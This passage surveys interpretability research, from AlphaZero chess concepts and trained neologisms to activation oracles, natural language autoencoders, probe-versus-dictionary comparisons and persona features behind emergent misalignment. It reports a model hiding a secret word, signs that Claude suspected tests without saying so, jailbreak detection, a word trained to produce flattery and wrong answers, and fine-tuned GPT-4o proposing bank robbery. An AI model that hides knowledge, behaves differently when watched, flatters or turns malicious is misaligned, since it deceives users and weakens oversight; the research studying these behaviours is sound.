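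The second filter tested novelty. The researchers took the main directions along which activations vary in grandmasters' games, did the same for AlphaZero's games, and tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed the second filter only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates after both filters.

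### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They solved a first set unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved a new set based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
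|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough that White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called that idea "not natural", but went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two.

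Schut and colleagues tried to describe what the two puzzles share, and suggested that it involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends. They admit that the common element is not obvious and that their description may miss much of the concept. They also point out that any description will make a new concept resemble old ones, because people associate words with ideas they already have.

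The experiment is encouraging but small. Each concept had only four puzzles per stage, and each grandmaster studied different concepts. The grandmasters also had no comparison group, unlike the student networks, which were compared with networks trained on random positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, although Schut and colleagues think players at this level do that anyway. Higher scores don't prove that a grandmaster grasped the concept the vector represents.

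### How much human chess went into the search?

The search was mainly inside-out, because nobody gave the algorithm a list of chess ideas. But Schut and colleagues did use human knowledge in other ways. They checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled, assumed that a concept is a sparse direction that motivates a plan, and used human games to decide which concepts were new. A concept could count as new under this last test even if people already knew it, since a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in games.

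The choice of pupils matters too. Schut and colleagues recruited world champions because a new idea was more likely to lie just beyond what they already knew. A concept further from human chess might pass both filters even though no pupil could learn it. Such concepts may exist. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines another network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50–65% in deeper layers. As with Othello, though, a low score may only mean that the network stores a familiar concept in an unexpected form.

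A dictionary study shows how easily a search for new chess ideas can fall back on existing terms. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) also compared preferred and inferior lines, using an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Poupart illustrated the method with selected features, described in terms such as "rook threat" and the protection of pieces. The dictionary may contain stranger features, but those are harder to present in a paper.

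### Training a new word

Grandmasters can learn from a few positions, but they still need a way to discuss what they have learned. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin words for machine concepts. For example, calling a neuron that tracks the sentiment of a text the "sentiment neuron" suggests that the machine's category is the same as the human one, while a new word reminds people that the two probably differ.

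Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may always be able to express what a new word would, but they ask the reader to imagine describing a house every time instead of saying "house". People can also combine short words, as in "houseboat". This is a good argument for coining a word once somebody understands a concept, but it doesn't explain how they come to understand it.

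To teach a language model the invented word, the researchers add a list of numbers for it to the model's lists for existing words. They then use the word in prompts such as "Give me a ~x answer", where "~x" is the new word. Each prompt comes with one response that shows the desired quality and one that doesn't. Training changes only the new list, making responses with the quality more likely and those without it less likely. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

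One such word made responses more varied. Without the word, when Hewitt and colleagues asked a Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of having guessed a randomly chosen target, whereas random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten. Its guesses varied much more with the new word.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven qualities in a small model, Gemma 3 4B, then asked the model questions about what each word meant. A second model condensed the answers into a description. The researchers tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. In the results below, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples.

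| Quality | New word | Model's description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, so ordinary language can produce most of the same effects. But a person would not have chosen some of the synonyms. In an early trial, the model generated "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average. The same request to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cut the median from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a "machine-only synonym".

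Conversely, a description can make sense to people without having the expected effect on the model. "Detailed" is a sensible synonym for a word that produces long text, but asking for a detailed answer made the responses slightly shorter.

### Whose concept does the word carry?

A word trained on examples of flattery is outside-in, like a contrastive direction, and may not match any concept the model already had. Two experiments come closer to a machine's own category. In the first paper, Gemma scored several of its own responses to each request, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" good in this sense, and refused when asked for one that was "extremely not" good. But its average scores for the two kinds of response were only 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The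 follow-up trained a word for responses that Gemini would consider more probable than a reference answer, a quality with no everyday name. The word worked 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained examples instead.

People still chose to ask about quality and probability in these experiments. The method could start from the inside if the examples came from something an algorithm had found, such as texts that do and don't activate an unexplained feature. The new word would then let people easily call up the pattern and combine it with other words, though they would still have to learn its meaning from the results.

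### Asking a model to read activations

Another approach is to have a language model put the activations into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder, and the researchers add the activation they want to ask about at the placeholder's position:

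h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at that position, v is the activation under study, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The scaling makes v as long as h, so activations from any source have comparable strength. The oracles trained on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the text before or after an activation.

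In one test, the researchers used models that would give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. To test whether oracles can do more than recover the input text, the researchers also trained models on facts about fictional people, then took activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. Oracles for three open models correctly answered questions such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, and one for Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 35% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and give an answer even when they have little information.

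Later work has tried to improve the training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds faults in the original data and proposes using activations from several layers at once. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to describe a dictionary feature from its vector alone, without the passages that standard labelling uses. But like a probe, a model trained on correct answers needs examples of concepts people already have.

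Natural language autoencoders avoid this requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use one model, the verbaliser, to turn an activation into a short text, and another, the reconstructor, to turn the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for a small distance between the original a and the reconstruction â. The researchers report the result as:

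share explained = 1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − mean a‖²)

For three Claude models, the descriptions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions also contain invented details. For example, the verbaliser might describe a text about a historical dynasty by naming a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually fit the theme even when the specifics are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring positions. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important findings by other means.

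### Does a fluent description translate the concept away?

A high reconstruction score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Suppose a network has a category that people lack, and its activation is A when the category applies and B when it doesn't. The verbaliser could write "a sad poem" for A and "a happy poem" for B, and the reconstructor could learn to turn each phrase back into the right activation. The score would be perfect, and it would still be perfect if both swapped the phrases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does.

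In practice, training starts from human language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it also strongly favours describing an unfamiliar category in familiar terms. It doesn't always keep the descriptions accurate, either. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in artificial settings where the truth was known, pairs trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

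There is also good evidence that the descriptions follow the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". The descriptions of the results mostly named the expected word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of a planned rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words to match. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

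These successes all involve concepts with names. So do most tests of hidden knowledge, such as the one in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) whose answer is the native language of an essay's writer. For an unfamiliar concept, researchers would have no answer to check against. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call a description false even if it mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, because an implausible description could conceivably be right about the computation. Researchers have no way to recognise nonsense if they keep every odd description, but they may lose the interesting ones if they discard them all.

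A translation into familiar words can still be accurate, because several ordinary words together can convey a new idea, as they did for the mouse's "trajectory phase". A description is most likely to mislead when it is short, fluent and plausible, because then nobody has a reason to look for what it left out.

### Leaving the feature unnamed

Researchers can also identify a feature without naming it, by its causal role, meaning what activates it and what changes when they alter it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers suppressed that feature and added one related to California, the model answered "Sacramento". The result would be the same if both features had numbers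 instead of labels.

For a concept like the one behind AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, researchers could record which positions activate its vector and which moves change when they remove the vector, then predict the concept's effect in new positions. If the predictions were correct, the researchers would know something useful about the concept even if nobody could put it into words.

However, this work is slow. The Dallas analysis took a lot of human effort for one prompt, and a large model has millions of features. The researchers also found the features in a substitute network trained to imitate Claude, although they measured the effect in Claude itself. Finally, a feature's causal role is known only for the inputs people have tested, so two features that behave identically in every test could still differ on other inputs.

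For safety, people also have to decide what a feature's effects mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and steering the model with the difference between the two versions changed its choices. They read this as evidence about what the model believed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* replies that the steered state could equally represent the instructions or be a tendency towards certain outputs, since either would respond to the steering in the same way.

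An auditor doesn't need a word for what feature 4,327 represents to find out whether it makes an agent delete files without permission. Predicting behaviour that hasn't happened yet is harder, because it can depend on what the feature represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so, and these signs weakened when they made the tests more realistic. The same thing would have happened if Claude were only reacting to artificial formatting. If Claude does suspect a test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use, whereas a reaction to formatting might be harmless. An auditor could try to tell the two apart with a prompt that is laid out like a test but clearly comes from a real customer. To design that prompt, the auditor already needs the human concepts of a test and a suspicion, even if the feature has only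 a number.

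## Which approach does better on known concepts, and which on unknown ones?

An auditor who already knows which concept to look for, such as harmful requests, can train a probe for it or search for a matching dictionary feature. Three teams compared these options in 2025, and the probes mostly did better.

### 113 yes-or-no questions

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. They recorded the activation of Gemma 2 9B at the end of each text and trained ordinary probes on the whole activation. For the dictionary probes, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a logistic regression on those.

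A dictionary loses some information, so the researchers didn't expect it to do better when clean data was plentiful. They hoped that a short list of meaningful features would leave a probe fewer ways to go wrong when examples were scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled.

Trying many dictionaries and reporting the best test score would reward luck. The researchers instead imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on separate validation data, first from five ordinary methods and then from the same five plus the dictionary probes:

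benefit of dictionaries = test score of the pick from the larger set − test score of the pick from the smaller set

With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner picked a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Dictionaries didn't help meaningfully when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. They also had no advantage over logistic regression when the researchers randomly flipped some of the training labels.

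When the researchers changed the test data on eight tasks, for example by translating it, the dictionary probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. On French text its score fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that dictionary probes using features from the whole text, instead of only its end, slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that with this change, dictionary probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When they let the ordinary probes use the whole text too, the share fell to 8.7%.

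### Harmful requests in disguise

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries help a detector cope with new kinds of harmful request. They added jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to some harmful requests. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones that only ask how many words a dangerous request contains. The test set used different jailbreaks, different ways of making harmless prompts look harmful, and different source collections from the training set.

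The dictionary had no advantage over an ordinary linear probe in this comparison. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. No single dictionary feature could fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The probe might still fail on other data, since Wang and colleagues found that the performance of similar detectors collapsed on an unfamiliar set.

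The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after this and similar results, but it had found one good use for them, which was spotting misleading clues in a dataset. In an early version of the experiment, a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed such clues before the final comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well.

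### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection. They took 500 concepts from the labels of existing dictionary features for two Gemma 2 models and had a language model write 144 training examples for each concept. The detection test included hard cases that used a related word in a different sense.

For steering, each method had to work the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score was:

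score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a method gets no credit for forcing in the concept at the cost of nonsense. These are averages over both models:

| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Contrastive direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
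| Dictionary feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The two dictionary rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing features by example instead of by label closed about 90% of the gap in detection between dictionaries and contrastive directions, so most of the gap came from poor labels. Word counts did almost as well, which suggests that the examples contained obvious verbal clues. The steering scores are harder to dismiss, because choosing features that detected concepts better did not improve them.

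Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly revised the steering result in *Steering LLMs?* by replacing the automatic labels with tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They matched tags to the features that were active on the same posts, kept the 50 best matches, and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the features worked about as well as LoRA, a form of retraining that trains only a small number of added weights, had in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

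The tags were simpler than the AxBench concepts, and prompting also scored higher on them. But on the rating for the concept alone, the gap between the features and prompting nearly closed, so simpler tags can't explain all of the features' improvement. Because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, their result shows that dictionaries contain good controls for some familiar topics, but not that a user who names a topic will find one.

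Newer results on detection have been less favourable to dictionaries. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier trained on an image network's activations had an F1 score of 0.998, while the best combinations of features from two kinds of dictionary reached 0.897 and 0.752. The classifier had more help from labels, so the comparison is uneven. Choi and colleagues' more consistent dictionaries did about as well as the best sparse autoencoders on the same 113 tasks, so greater consistency brought no clear improvement in detection.

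### What does losing to a probe show?

The dictionary may have missed, blurred or split up a category for harmful requests that the network does have. Or the dictionary may be accurate, and the network may not use the researchers' category. A probe can then use the labels to build "harmful" out of many parts, while a short list of features can't. A commenter on the DeepMind post called the network's version "schmarmful intent", a category that nearly always agrees with the human one but isn't the same. In that case the dictionary would do worse on the test because it accurately represented the network's own categories.

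The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such tests don't measure the quality of a dictionary. Even if a dictionary split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise better to new data. Marks thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few reasonable concepts, a hypothesis that is not about sparse autoencoders. A fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the classifier may use.

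Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this. They had a language model rank eight features by relevance, then dropped the less relevant ones. This raised scores on altered data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the scores had fallen when the data changed. But results from Korznikov and colleagues support the objection, because their partly random dictionaries did almost as well as trained ones on this kind of test.

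A member of the DeepMind team replied that the probing experiment was only one of several reasons for losing confidence. Other practical tests had failed, dictionaries had many known flaws, and most of their successes were in contrived settings or in discovery. The team member would have accepted a dictionary that did slightly worse than the probe, but took the large gap to mean that the dictionary had not found the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

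That reply is a good reason not to use a dictionary to detect harmful requests. It doesn't refute Marks's point, because it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

### Telling the explanations apart

Changing the dictionary while keeping the network and the human labels fixed can show how much of its gap with an ordinary probe it causes. Smith and colleagues trained their dictionaries further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. The network's categories had not changed, so that half came from the dictionaries.

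They also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's full reconstruction of each activation. This probe could combine all the features, so it didn't matter how the dictionary had split information among them. The dictionary had still discarded information that the detector needed, so on new data this probe scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations, compared with 0.002 lower on familiar test data.

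Othello-GPT provides another check because researchers know more about which categories it uses. The network represented whether each square was "mine" or "yours", but the dictionaries usually had no separate feature for a fact such as "this square is mine".

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found that sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, and they too traced the failure mainly to poorly learned dictionary vectors. According to the paper's title, linear probes also fail at this, so a probe that does better on one kind of new data may not do better on another.

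None of this rules out "schmarmful intent". The commenter suggested testing for it by predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request, instead of human labels. Suppose a feature and the human labels disagree about 100 requests. If the model's refusals match the feature on most of them, the feature is probably closer to the network's own category. If they match the human labels, the feature is probably a poor detector. Researchers should also train a probe on the refusals themselves, since it might predict them better than either the feature or the labels.

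In the earlier study of refusal in a small Qwen model, removing a single feature suppressed refusals. For that behaviour, at least, training a dictionary on suitable text had identified a feature the network used.

The evidence so far therefore suggests that faulty dictionaries cause a large part of the problem, but no one has yet measured how much is due to different categories.

### When the concept is the answer

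Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the negative results also all come from tasks where the concept is an input, meaning that a researcher names it and the method has to detect or produce it. They think sparse autoencoders are most useful when the concept is the output, as in the question "What makes people click on a headline?" A probe can't answer that, because somebody has to choose a concept before training the probe. The group, which includes the three researchers behind the theory of atomic features, doesn't rule out using sparse autoencoders for known concepts.

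They call a concept "unknown" when the researcher doesn't know that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is ordinary. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks. They also define a concept by a description in natural language, so their claim doesn't cover a dictionary feature that nobody can describe.

Their strongest case is a 2025 method for generating hypotheses from text, developed by Movva and co-authors. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps. First, a sparse autoencoder turns each text, such as a headline, into a list of feature values z. Next, a statistical model picks the features that best predict the outcome y, such as the number of clicks. A common choice is the LASSO, which finds weights w that make this sum as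 small as possible:

Σ (y − w · z)² + λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …)

The second part pushes most weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of features. Finally, a language model compares texts that strongly activate each chosen feature with texts that don't, and writes the difference as a hypothesis.

Peng and colleagues report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, sorting texts by topic or counting phrases, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Selecting entries of the original text vectors, without the dictionary, also did worse.

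A feature can be useful here even if it is a poor detector. Suppose 200 of 1,000 headlines involve surprise, and a feature is active on only 80 of those 200, so it misses 60% of them. The 80 headlines may still be enough for a language model to suggest "surprise". The model can then mark all 200 without the feature, and the researchers can check whether those headlines got more clicks.

Peng and colleagues are right that this check catches false leads, but it can't find a concept for which the dictionary has no feature, and rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. What counts as a discovery also depends on human categories, because people choose the outcome to predict. In the conditional version of the method, they also choose known factors to control for, so that a feature isn't picked only because it tracks one of them.

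### A language model with and without a dictionary

For unknown concepts, the natural alternative to a sparse autoencoder is a language model that reads the data and describes patterns in it. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B with a dictionary of about 65,000 features and recorded which features were active in each text. To compare two collections of texts, they looked for the features whose frequencies differed most.

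The method was first checked on collections with known differences, such as film genres. Top features scored 1 for the right answer and 0.5 for a related one, and they averaged 0.75 on films and 0.8 on responses written in different tones. The method was then used to compare xAI's Grok 4 with nine other models. Grok 4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. The differences found with the dictionary were generally larger than those found by language models alone, and using the language models cost two to eight times as much.

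Another test looked for unexpected pairs of concepts. The researchers hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones, for example texts in Croatian with many emojis. They measured how strongly two features x and y go together with:

NPMI = ln( p(x and y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ) / (−ln p(x and y))

Here p is the share of texts in which a feature, or both features, are active. The result is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. If only the ten planted texts were in Croatian and 20 texts had emojis, the value would be ln(0.01 / (0.01 × 0.02)) / (−ln 0.01) ≈ 0.85. The researchers ignored pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those are unsurprising. The dictionary method recovered the planted pairs. A language model that read the same texts found the pairs when the texts were in some orders but missed them in others.

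This is good evidence that dictionaries can help, but both methods used language models. The dictionary method used them to label features and to summarise and check the results. The dictionary added a consistent count of thousands of properties across every text. The researchers mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, and a stronger model might miss less.

### An unexpected phrase

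Jiang and colleagues also used their method to audit the post-training data of Tulu 3, an open language model, for odd correlations. They found that answers to maths prompts in a particular format tended to include the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned this pattern and produced the phrase when given such prompts.

The phrase is harmless, but auditors would want to know about any behaviour that a special format can trigger, and nobody would have trained a probe for this one. A simpler method, such as counting repeated phrases across answers, might have found it. The features also came from Llama's activations on Tulu's training data, not from Tulu's own, so the audit found a real behaviour but didn't show what categories Tulu uses.

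Simple methods have matched dictionaries in similar cases. Marks mentions an auditing exercise in which searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. Kantamneni and colleagues used a dictionary feature to find that the AI-written texts in one collection ended with a full stop more often than the human ones. They later reached the same conclusion when they ran an ordinary probe on other text and saw that it was most active on punctuation. However, a dictionary can list several clues separately, whereas a probe combines them all into one score.

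Dictionaries do better than probes on unknown concepts, because a probe needs a concept chosen in advance. Dictionaries also have an advantage over a language model reading the data, but it is smaller and less certain, and comes mostly from their lower cost and greater thoroughness.

### Known concepts without clean examples

Sometimes people know which concept they care about but lack examples that distinguish it from another. Such cases don't fit the division between known and unknown concepts. Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from them, and only about 35% from finding problems that nobody anticipated.

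One of Marks's examples is a biography classifier that had learned to rely on gender. He and his colleagues removed the features that looked related to gender, without needing labelled data that isolated gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks still thinks removing features could work where no such shortcut exists.

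Kantamneni and colleagues found a related use for dictionary features in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature, learned without these labels, was active on ungrammatical text but often didn't match the labels. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the feature was right more often than an ordinary probe, which had been trained on the faulty labels. Across all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

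The hardest case is the one in ARC's diamond story, where people's labels can't distinguish reporting the truth from reporting what a person would believe. Marks gives almost the same example. A probe depends on those labels, whereas a dictionary might have a separate feature for each kind of reporting. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise in practice, since people willing to put that much effort into interpretability could collect better examples instead. That reply works for gender in biographies, but it is less convincing when a system has information its overseers can't check, because they couldn't determine the right labels with any amount of effort.

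## What do the two approaches find when they study the same behaviour?

In 2025 researchers used both approaches to study the same behaviour, emergent misalignment. Betley and co-authors had discovered it when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with bad advice. They trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When they asked a copy trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct answers didn't behave this way.

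Researchers wanted to know which concepts inside the network had changed, because a description of the training data, such as "wrong car advice", doesn't explain why the model became malicious in general.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, started from the inside. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations before its chat training. They ran 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour through the model before and after the harmful training, and calculated for each feature:

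change = average activity after training − average activity before training

The researchers averaged the changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and had another model grade the answers. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment at one fixed strength, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects, and only then read their top-activating examples and named them.

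The most powerful was feature 10, so called because nine others had increased more. Adding its vector made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. The change in this feature separated all the misaligned models the researchers examined from the well-behaved ones. The feature also rose in models trained on only 5% bad data, which still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The researchers named it "toxic persona". Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

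Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the exercise on four open models, but they read the labels before steering. From the features that had changed most, they picked about 30 per model whose labels looked relevant, and a fifth of these caused misalignment. One in Gemma 3 27B, labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. On the other three models, they also steered with random features from the same pool, which almost never caused misalignment, so the labels were informative. But the size of a feature's change did not predict its effect, and the researchers acknowledge they may have missed relevant features with innocent-looking labels.

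### Starting with the word "evil"

Chen, Arditi and co-authors introduced Anthropic's persona vectors, an outside-in method, in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a character trait. The persona vector for "evil" is a direction found by contrasting prompts that encourage the trait with prompts that discourage it.

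Adding the vector makes a model display the trait, and measuring activations along the vector shows whether the model is shifting toward it. Researchers can also screen training data by measuring how far each example departs from the model's usual activations along the vector. This can flag harmful examples that filters based on language models miss.

Soligo and co-authors (2025) began with behaviour instead of a word. As Wang and colleagues describe it, they computed a contrastive direction between a misaligned model's bad answers and its aligned ones. Steering with it made a normal model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them behave better. They found directions for particular kinds of misalignment in the same way. This is still an outside-in search, because somebody first has to sort the answers into aligned and misaligned.

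### What could each have found alone?

A reader of the malicious answers might have thought of "evil" without a dictionary, and Soligo and co-authors found a direction that controls the behaviour without one. The dictionary mainly helped by splitting the behaviour into parts. Two sarcasm features became more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which also gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. Few people would have thought to look for sarcasm or understatement after reading about insecure code.

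Vetter and colleagues also found features that had weakened, including some for refusals and for the model's identity as an assistant. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature labelled "Assistant role-claims" cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%, an intervention that a researcher with only an "evil" vector would have had no reason to try.

However, the inside-out search relied on much the same human idea. The 44 prompts came from researchers who had already seen the behaviour, and the grader's instructions were to rate "how evil the model is" on a scale from 1 to 5.

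Wang and colleagues tested whether they needed the prompts by ranking features using only examples from the training data. "Toxic persona" ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Someone who checked the top 73 features would have found all four, but two of the final ten features fell outside the top 1,000. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training shifted activations in fairly similar ways on the training prompts and the test prompts, which may explain why ranking on training data worked as well as it did.

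But a ranking only supplies candidates. The researchers still needed a test for misalignment to find out which candidates cause it. They say they don't know how well the method would work on a behaviour nobody has noticed.

### Do the directions agree?

GPT-4o's activations are not public, so outsiders can't measure the angle between its "toxic persona" feature and an "evil" vector. Arditi and Chen (2025), two of the researchers behind persona vectors, made a related comparison in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on bad medical advice and subtracted the original model's average activation from the misaligned model's. They then measured the cosine similarity between this difference and each of 131,072 dictionary vectors.

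Ten features judged relevant, including ones for jailbreaks and manipulation, had cosines between 0.08 and 0.13 with the difference vector. Among as many random vectors as there were features in total, the best match in a space of 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.07. The ten features therefore point partly in the same direction as the difference vector, but even the closest accounts for less than 2% of its squared length (0.134² ≈ 0.018). Removing all ten substantially reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. Many of the features also became more active after training on good medical advice, though less so, which means part of the change came from fine-tuning in general.

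Two directions with a small cosine can still have similar effects. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes directions for five traits, including autonomy and persistence. No two had a cosine above 0.086, yet steering with them changed the same broad tendency to act independently. The "evil" and "toxic persona" directions could likewise point different ways and still produce similar behaviour. Steering one model with each kind of direction and comparing the answers would test this.

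### Is it a toxic persona?

Wang and colleagues give five kinds of evidence for the feature's name. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and on offensive passages and jailbreaks in chats. Its activity distinguishes jailbreaks that give the model a new character from other jailbreaks, with a score of 0.93, where guessing would score 0.5. Steering with the feature makes GPT-4o write like a comically evil villain, and the feature's vector points towards words such as "killing" and "executions".

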